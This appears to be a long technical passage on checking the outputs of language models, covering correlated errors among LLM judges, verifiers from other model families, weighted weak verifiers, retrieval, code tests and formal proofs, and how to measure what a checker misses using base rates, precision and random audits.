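In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, each model decided whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. Kohli chose equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high annotator disagreement.

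The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

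Unanimous labels were also less reliable than they appeared. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

Many of the pairs are ambiguous, which could inflate the correlation, but Kohli's results suggest this is only part of the explanation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from each item's annotations. These were worth 4.0 to 5.8 judges, depending on the dataset. They fell short of ten because some items are hard for everyone, but they were worth about twice as much as the panel of models.

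Two more sets of sentences and a test of preferences between answers gave similar values, from 1.99 to 2.48. On all three, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A publisher would need labelled data to know which judge is best.

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found a similar correlation in a different task. Their judges decided whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as its colour. The panel had 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three model families with one prompt each were 91.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

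No single judge beat this panel, unlike in Kohli's study. But the researchers accepted the existing label without review wherever the panel's majority agreed with it, so the test favoured the panel. An expert re-examined 400 of the accepted labels and found 12 wrong, none of them among the 100 unanimous cases in the sample. Unanimity may be more trustworthy here because the judges had the text that settles most of the questions. The whole exercise cost about $23 per 1,000 products.

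The average correlation leaves out one important quantity, the share of cases that every model gets wrong. Suppose three checkers each accept 20 of 100 false claims, and each pair has 10 of those claims in common. The overlaps could take either of these forms:

| False claims accepted by | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 70 | 60 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly two | 30 | 0 |
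| All three | 0 | 10 |

Both cases have a pairwise correlation of 0.375. If a claim must pass all three checks, no false claims get through in the first case and 10 do in the second. If a majority decides, 30 get through in the first case and 10 in the second. A publisher therefore can't work out from the correlation which rule to use or how many errors will remain.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that average pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often all models fail together. That rate limits every vote or cascade that picks one of the models' own answers. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 language models in the study failed together on 5.2%, while standard statistical models based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the excess is uncertain.

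### Choosing a second check

The best second check is not always the most accurate one. If two checks accept wrong answers with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and their verdicts on wrong answers have correlation r, both accept a wrong answer with probability

q₁q₂ + r√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

Suppose the first check accepts 30% of wrong answers. If we add a similar check that also accepts 30%, and its errors correlate with the first check's at r = 0.5, then 19.5% of wrong answers pass both. If we instead add a weaker check that accepts 40% but has r = 0.1, only 14.2% pass both.

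A check bought from someone else may still make errors that correlate with the generator's. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) counts a check as independent only if its errors have causes unrelated to those of the generator's errors. By this standard, running a program or taking a measurement can be independent, but a second language model is not, even though it is external.

| Added check | Main extra cost | Errors that can still pass |
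|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | A second model's fee | Errors that most models share |
| Weighted mix of weak verifiers | Dozens of verdicts per answer, and a few labels | Errors that most of the verifiers share |
| Retrieved documents | Searching and reading | Claims with no query or a poor one, and misread evidence |
| Running code or calculations | Writing the tests | Wrong expected results or wrong inputs |
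| Formal proof | Translating the claim into a formal language | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |

Some methods described earlier also fit here. The cross-model probe uses a second model's internal activity. MirageCheck uses the same model but withholds the proposed answer, which makes the check somewhat different.

### Another model family

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models from seven families on nine sets of problems. They measured the benefit of a verifier as

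gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 problems right. A checker from its own family accepts 57 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, so 70% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 10 points over the generator alone. A checker from another family accepts 54 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, so 87% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 27 points, although it rejects more right answers.

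In the study, checking by a model from a different family brought larger gains than checking by one from the same family, and self-checking brought the smallest gains. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Reasoning training widened this difference in the two Qwen families where the researchers could measure it.

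The more similar the wording of the generator's and verifier's solutions, the more of the generator's wrong answers the verifier accepted, even when the models came from different families. Similarity may not be the whole cause, because accurate models probably write similar solutions, and earlier work found that their errors are harder to reject anyway.

Kohli's results are less encouraging. The average correlation between judges from the same family was about 0.44, compared with 0.39 between families, and the three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's worth fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

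Lu and colleagues' verifiers judged the models' own solutions, so using a verifier from another model family could remove a bias towards familiar reasoning. Kohli's judges labelled sentences written by people, where there was no such bias to remove. Using another family therefore seems worthwhile when the alternative is self-checking, but it helps much less with gaps in knowledge that most models share. Lu and colleagues' gains were largest in mathematics, logic and Sudoku, and smallest on questions of factual or specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes about as much knowledge as producing it.

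### A weighted mix of weak verifiers

A plain vote gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, which weights each verdict by how informative it is.

Suppose verifier A accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9 / 0.3, or 3. Verifier B accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so its rejection multiplies the odds by 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. If half of all answers are right, the odds start at 1. When A accepts an answer and B rejects it, a plain vote is tied, but the odds that the answer is right are 2.4 to 1, or a 71% chance.

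Weaver estimates these acceptance rates from how often each pair of verifiers agrees and from the overall share of right answers, which it estimates using labels for only about 1% of the questions. It also discards the weakest verifiers.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 open judges and scoring models helped choose one. The table gives accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and average accuracy over four question sets.

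| How the system chose an answer | GPQA Diamond | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked scoring models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 81.0% | 91.9% |

The table overstates the benefit of weighting, because the plain average used fewer verifiers. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave both methods the same verifiers, weighting added 2.4 to 10.1 points.

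Kohli found that weighting the nine judges by accuracy barely helped, raising the panel's score on the main test from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across all four datasets, the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. This is probably because Kohli's judges were all about equally good, with error rates between 28% and 36%, while the success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting can reduce the influence of bad verifiers, but it can't add information that all the verifiers lack.

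Weaver's calculation also assumes that the verifiers err independently once the truth is known. If the pool contained two copies of verifier A, the system would multiply the odds by 9 and report a 90% chance that the output is right, when the evidence supports only 75%. Because Weaver infers accuracy from agreement, it might also overrate verifiers that share a blind spot. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples.

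Running Weaver's full pool of verifiers takes more than 30 model calls for each candidate answer. A small model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept about 98% of the full pool's accuracy and cut the computation spent on checking by at least 97%. But it probably reproduces any errors in those scores.

### Retrieved documents

A checker that reads the trade ministry's review should share fewer errors with the generator than one that works from memory. But it has to find that review first, and what it finds depends on the query.

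Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the founder of a company called Acme was born in France. The evidence is in three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. A search for the original claim may miss the third passage, which shares only the word "France" with it. A system that finds the first two passages then has to search for Alder.

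The researchers tested the system on the same 293 claims, first with small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had used, then with the full collections, which included about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the system had to search the full collections. On the Wikipedia claims, the loss was concentrated among those that annotators had labelled as lacking enough evidence.

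More elaborate searching did not recover the loss. The researchers tried systems that asked follow-up questions, planned their searches in advance, or let the model choose its own search tools. On the small collections, these systems made two to nine times as many model calls as a single search but did not consistently improve accuracy. On the full collections, they changed which passages the checker read but brought no clear improvement.

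Finding the right passage does not guarantee the right verdict either. The system retrieved a sentence that directly contradicted the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model's written reasoning was that the claim was false, but its verdict was "supported". A validation rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed it. The model that reads the evidence can therefore add its own errors, and it may share some of them with the generator.

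Retrieval also can't help check a claim that the system never turned into a query. If the system selects the port-fee claim and skips the 12% export figure, even a perfect archive won't expose the false figure. A badly extracted claim, such as the export figure without its year, causes a similar failure. In the earlier formula, retrieval can raise d, the chance that a check detects an error, but it doesn't change e (extraction) or s (selection).

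### Running code and calculations

A computer runs a test exactly as written, however persuasive the answer is. But someone has to decide what result the test should check for. Suppose a program should report growth from 100 to 112 as 12%, but divides by the new value and reports 10.7%. A test written from the specification checks for 12%, so the program fails. If a model reads the faulty program first, it may write a test that checks for 10.7%, which the program passes.

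Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models wrote ten programs for each task in three standard benchmarks. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave at least one wrong result, dropped those that failed more than half the reference tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. The models' tests detected about 14% of these faults when written after the faulty code, compared with 25% when written independently of it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the difference.

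The independent tests still missed three-quarters of these deliberately difficult faults. Writing tests first takes little effort, but a model that misreads the task will probably make the same mistake in both the test and the program. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) counted individual tests instead of faults. A useful test should fail on the faulty code and pass on the corrected version. Only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote when given faulty code did both.

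A system can also write many possible checks and keep the best ones. In *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had a model write short Python functions that test an output, then searched for a small set whose combined results best matched the intended standard. The selected sets scored up to 55 F1 points higher than the model's first drafts. This is a best-case figure, but it suggests that a model's first choice of what to test can be poor.

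Calculations have the same limits, since correct arithmetic on a wrong growth rate still gives a wrong forecast. Yin also points out that substituting a proposed solution into an equation can confirm that it works, but can't show that no solution is missing. For x² = 9, the check accepts x = 3 but doesn't show that −3 is also a solution.

### Formal proof

Lean, the proof-checking language that FaithSieve uses, accepts a proof only if the formal statement follows from its assumptions. Fluency and confidence don't affect the result. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

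*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen et al., 2026) gives an example from a collection of mathematical results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs. One manuscript requires a simplicial complex, a kind of geometric object, to be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the formal version omits this condition. Lean therefore checked a slightly different statement from the one in the manuscript.

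Some mistranslations can be discovered when people try to prove the formal statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If the formal version omits the condition that the set is not empty, the statement is false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. Nobody can prove it, and the failed attempts may lead someone to the mistake.

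An extra assumption is more dangerous because it can make the proof easier. Qiu and colleagues describe a theorem about a quantity that changes in random steps, where each step averages zero given everything known beforehand. An early formal version also required each step to be known in advance. A step known in advance that averages zero must be zero, so the theorem applied only to quantities that never change. The project's developers later corrected the formal version.

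Such mismatches seem to be common in automatic translations. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap*, one system changed the meaning in 19% of its translations of graduate-level analysis. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier project, FormalMATH, whose check of meaning rejected 60.7% of the statements that Lean could read.

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended claim again relies on a reader who can make mistakes. LeanReviewBench contains 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects, each paired with the mathematical claim it should express. In 110 of these pairs, the statement does not match the claim. This share does not indicate how common mismatches are in Lean projects generally, because the researchers looked for candidates in records of corrections and disputes.

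The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the pairs correctly and missed about 19% of the mismatches. A more structured prompt cut the misses to 7% but caused so many false alarms that accuracy fell to 74.6%. The scores may be somewhat too high, because a related model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the labels and a person decided only the cases it was unsure about. If both models misread a statement in the same way, the benchmark could count the error as a correct answer.

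Formal tools also leave many cases undecided. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), three models wrote formal specifications for 303 C functions from three kinds of input. VeriFast, a program that proves properties of C code, verified 31.4% of the 2,727 results. The rest were unproven, but not necessarily faulty.

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) compared formal tools with language models at finding memory errors in code. CPAchecker, a formal tool, made no mistakes but left 247 cases undecided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 4 faulty programs but raised 354 false alarms, while GPT-5.4 missed 165 and raised 230. A developer could run the formal tool first and use a language model only on the cases it leaves undecided. The model could then make mistakes only on those cases, though they may be hard for it too.

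This method can't check most of the market report. A proof can show that $2.24 per share follows from 12% growth and the other assumptions, but the growth rate has to come from the ministry's review.

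## Measuring what a checker misses

A developer can review a checker's rejections to find out how many are right, but has no list of the errors it misses. To count those, someone has to find the errors in a set of texts without the checker's help and then see how many the checker caught.

### Collecting and labelling errors

A checker should be tested on texts from the generator it will check. Many benchmarks use planted errors instead, because natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews with the papers under review and found only 20 errors. If a checker caught 16 of those 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%.

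Planted errors are easy to count, but *Mycelium* (2026), a study of detection benchmarks, warns that results on planted errors may not hold for natural ones. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on 2,526 bibliography entries, some accurate and some not. GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the errors a program made by editing an entry, but only 66% of those a language model wrote.

The checker also caught 89% of 46 false citations from published papers, so natural errors are not always harder to catch than edited ones. Most of these citations had several faults each, while most of the edited ones had only one. They also came from earlier audits, so someone had already noticed them, and the set probably contains too few of the errors that people miss.

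A complete hand check of one generator's output avoids that bias. HALLMARK includes 341 citations from such a check of two old ChatGPT models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of GPT-3.5's false citations and 58% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 invented fewer papers, and more of its errors were wrong details about real papers. A developer who changes generators should therefore collect new errors.

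If natural errors are too rare, the developer can make the generator err more often, for instance by withholding a document it needs. Another option is to test on both natural and planted errors, as *OptArgus* (2026) does for mathematical optimisation models. Planted errors still need checking. In one part of HALLMARK, 23 of the 113 supposedly false citations written by a language model turned out to be real.

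Annotators should label the claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. *Poli-Bias* (2026) reused labels from people who had seen an earlier AI judge's assessments, and warns that such labels inflate the scores of any judge that resembles the earlier one. Higher agreement between annotators doesn't prove that the labels improved. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling videos agreed more with one another when they saw AI suggestions (0.67, compared with 0.62 without them, where 1 is perfect), but they matched the group's consensus about equally well either way.

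Even a general hint may change the labels. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had clinicians assess GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions. Before the last 170, they told the clinicians that the model did poorly on this set. The one clinician who assessed every answer agreed with the model 69% of the time before the hint and 58% after it. The others' agreement did not change.

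The labels should also apply to individual claims. *Averaging Bias* (2026) found that when people label a whole response, the label is more like an average over its sentences than a strict test that the response fails if any sentence is unsupported. If annotators approve a long answer with one false claim, a checker that catches the claim will appear to be wrong.

### Scoring each stage

Annotators should mark errors in the full text before the system splits it, so the developer can follow each error through extraction, selection and judgement.

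| Stage | Errors that get through to the next stage | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| In the text | 60 | – |
| Extracted as a checkable claim | 54 | 90% |
| Selected for checking | 27 | 50% |
| Rejected by the checker | 21 | 78% |

The system catches 35% of the errors, but a benchmark that supplied only the 27 selected claims would give a catch rate of 78%. The developer should make the same table for only the errors that the generator stated confidently, since the overall figures can hide a selection rate near zero for those.

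It helps to run the checker once on every claim in the test set, including those the system would normally skip, and save the verdicts. The developer can then work out, without running more checks, what any other selection rule would have caught.

The comparison with random selection should be at equal cost, including the cost of ranking. Suppose a system ranks 40 claims and checks the top 10, and the ranking costs as much as 8 checks. For the same money, the publisher could check 18 claims at random, which would include 45% of the errors on average. The ranking is worth having only if its top 10 contain more than 45% of the errors. Random selection can be hard to beat, as it was in one of the cascades described earlier.

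Pavlíček and colleagues show how to trace errors within the final stage. They knew which passages human annotators had relied on for most of their 293 claims, so they could see where those passages dropped out. The table covers the fact-checker's errors on these claims with the small and full collections described earlier.

| What happened to the annotators' evidence | Errors, small collections | Errors, full collections |
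|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but evidence selection dropped some of it | 2 | 3 |
| The system failed to complete the task | 4 | 2 |
| The model received all of it, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

Evidence selection, which picks up to eight passages for the model to read, accounted for very few errors in either condition. With the small collections, nearly all the remaining errors arose in judgement. With the full collections, 65 of the 90 errors involved evidence that was missing or that the search did not find. A developer who tested only with the small collections would work on the wrong part of the system.

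The table shows where evidence was lost, but the loss is not always why the system erred, because other passages might have been enough for a correct verdict. For claims checked against full web pages, the researchers could tell only whether the system had reached the right page, so in some of the 20 errors in the last column, it may not have had the decisive passage.

They also recorded each verdict before and after the automatic validation rules. With the small collections, the rules changed 24 verdicts, turning 10 right ones wrong and 5 wrong ones right. One rule was meant for claims about what somebody said, but "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because "states" can be a verb. On real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. Without the saved verdicts, the errors caused by the rules would have looked like the result of an overcautious model.

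Small differences between systems should be compared with a repeat run of the same system, because its verdicts can change from run to run. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran one system twice on identical inputs, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed, and 11 of those changes made a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right.

The study doesn't test claim selection. The researchers took the claims from existing datasets and checked every one, so e and s were both 1 by design, and the table breaks down only d. A test of extraction and selection has to start from the full text.

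### Rejections for the wrong reason

A checker can also get credit for catching an error that it did not find. Suppose a draft claims that exports rose 12% in 2025, but the figure is for a different year. The checker rejects the claim on the false grounds that the ministry publishes no export figures. If the publisher just deletes rejected claims, the wrong reason does not affect the result. If a model uses the criticism to revise the text, it may replace one false statement with another. The checker may also accept the next figure that comes from the wrong year.

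FindTheFlaws tests for this with solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Each flawed solution comes with a record of where the error is or what is wrong. One model judges whether a solution is flawed, and a second model compares the first model's explanation with the recorded error. Recchia and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table gives the best score on each task, so the scores may come from different models.

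| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Naming the actual flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science solutions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Solutions that apply theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% |

The two columns use different measures, so the gap between them is not a count of wrong reasons. But the models also rank differently in the two columns. On the science solutions, GPT-4o told correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 did, but it named the actual flaw less often. A developer who compared only their verdicts would have missed this difference.

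The hardest test used 294 arguments that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of cases, compared with 26% for human experts. The experts' low agreement suggests that some cases have no single right answer.

Experts found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that had the right verdict. GPT-4 wrote these arguments, and for many of them the prompt had told it which verdict to defend, so a critic that reaches its own verdict may give bad reasons less often.

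A developer can report two catch rates. If a critic rejects 80 of 100 false claims and gives the right reason for 60 of those rejections, its catch rate is 80% as a filter and at most 60% as a guide to revision.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose 2% of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. It flags 16 of the 20 false claims and 98 of the 980 true ones. Of its 114 flags, 16 (14%) are correct. Its accuracy is 89.8%, yet a program that accepted everything would be 98% accurate.

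The share of false claims is the base rate, π. With d for the catch rate and f for the false rejection rate, the precision of the flags (the share that are right) is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

On a benchmark where half the claims are false, the same checker would have a precision of 89%. Reviewers would have a very different experience of the tool, even though d and f are unchanged.

Accuracy has the same problem on Pavlíček and colleagues' real-world claims. Their system scored 65%, while answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66%. On balanced accuracy, which weights each kind of verdict equally, the system scored 58% and the constant answer 25%.

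Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because checkers with different error rates can get the same score. The checker in the example scores 85%, and so does one that catches 95% of false claims and wrongly flags 25% of true ones. With a base rate of 2%, the second checker would raise 264 flags per 1,000 claims, and 19 of those flags would be correct. Developers should therefore report d and f separately and estimate the base rate for the text they plan to check.

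An average score can also hide the kinds of claim a checker handles badly. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for examples from LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that Hobbs and Hinson used. Most of the reasoning consisted of finding a passage that matched the claim. Step-by-step checking made up only about 0.9% of cases even in the component dataset where it was most common. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a checker can handle claims that need calculation. Rao and Callison-Burch excluded the roughly one-fifth of examples on which the model disagreed with the official label, and these may have included harder ones.

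The developer should choose the checker's threshold on one set of documents and measure its error rates on another, because a threshold partly fits chance features of the claims used to choose it. The sets also have to be large. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 of 100 true claims, its real false rejection rate could be from about 2% to 11%. If 2% of claims are false and the checker catches 80% of them, its precision would be about 45% with a false rejection rate of 2%, and about 13% with a rate of 11%.

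### When citation checkers are worth using

HALLMARK applies this reasoning to tools that check whether a citation's title, authors, venue and other details are accurate, but not whether the cited work supports the text. The table applies the tools' measured error rates to 1,000 citations, 20 of which are false.

| Checker | False citations caught | Accurate citations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
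| Lookup of the document's DOI, a permanent identifier | 4 | 42 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, a rule-based program | 16 | 50 | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 if unsure | 20 | 36 | 35% |

The last two rows are best-case figures, because Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. On a second set of citations, the program's false rejection rate was 8.0% instead of 5.1%, which would lower its precision from 25% to about 18%.

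Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more false citations but did not improve its precision. The model tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues tested this rule by matching titles in three databases. Flagging every citation missing from at least one database caught 84% of the false ones but also flagged 73% of the accurate ones. Flagging only those missing from all three reduced wrong flags to 5% of the accurate citations but caught only 25% of the false ones, because a real title with the wrong authors still produces a match.

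Which checker is worth using depends on the setting:

- A conference that screens thousands of papers has few false citations and limited time to review flags. It should choose a checker with a low false rejection rate that still catches a useful share of errors.
- An author who checks an AI-drafted bibliography may face a much higher base rate. If 30% of the citations were false, Claude Opus 4.7's precision would be 72%, so a high catch rate becomes more valuable.
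- If a missed fabrication would be very costly, or people will review every flag anyway, a high catch rate can justify many false alarms.

Kim and colleagues recommend treating a flag as a reason for human review, since a flag amounts to an accusation against a named author. The ranking also depends on what counts as an error. If citing a real paper with the wrong venue doesn't count, bibtex-updater alone ranks above bibtex-updater combined with Sonnet.

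These measurements do not stay valid for long. On the same citations, Claude Opus 4.7's false rejection rate rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of real papers published in 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended. Changing only the wording of the prompt also moved a model's false rejection rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the models' ranking hardly changed.

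The 2% base rate may also be too high. The company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Since a paper usually cites dozens of works, the share of individual citations that are fabricated would be far lower. The base rate could still be near 2% if GPTZero's audit missed most fabricated citations or if other kinds of error are much more common. At a base rate of 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.7's precision would be 3%.

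### Auditing the claims that passed

Kim and colleagues discuss a study that counted false citations in 2.5 million biomedical papers. The count could be far too low because the study's own validation "estimates precision but not recall".

Evaluators can measure what a checker misses by thoroughly checking a random sample of the claims it skipped or passed. This is the only direct way to find the confident errors that selection by uncertainty overlooks, because a claim's chance of being sampled doesn't depend on how it looks.

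An audit that finds nothing still sets a limit. If a share p of the claims is wrong, the chance that n random claims contain no error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If auditors check 300 claims and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. That could still mean nearly 1,000 errors among 100,000 claims. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the auditors would have to check about 3,000 claims and find no errors.

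If the audit finds errors, the publisher can estimate how many the system misses. Suppose a system processes 10,000 claims and rejects 200, and reviewers confirm that 150 of the rejected claims were false. An audit of 300 of the other 9,800 claims finds 6 errors, a rate of 2%, which implies about 196 errors in all 9,800. The system therefore caught about 43% of all the errors. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be from about 26% to 67%, but the publisher could not have estimated it from the 150 confirmed rejections alone.

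A publisher that is mainly worried about confident errors can sample more heavily from confidently worded claims, but must then weight the results by the size of each group when estimating the overall rate. The sample should also cover many documents. Errors in one document often share a cause, so 300 claims from three reports provide much less information than 300 claims from 300 reports.

The auditors will miss some errors too. If they recognise only 80% of the errors they examine, the limit from a clean audit of 300 claims rises from 1% to about 1.25%. People with access to the sources are a much better choice for the audit than the original checker, which would tend to pass the same errors again. Mixing in some unmarked rejected claims keeps the auditors from assuming that everything in the sample is probably fine. They should also read some complete passages from the original text, because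 a sample of extracted claims can't contain an error that the splitter left out.
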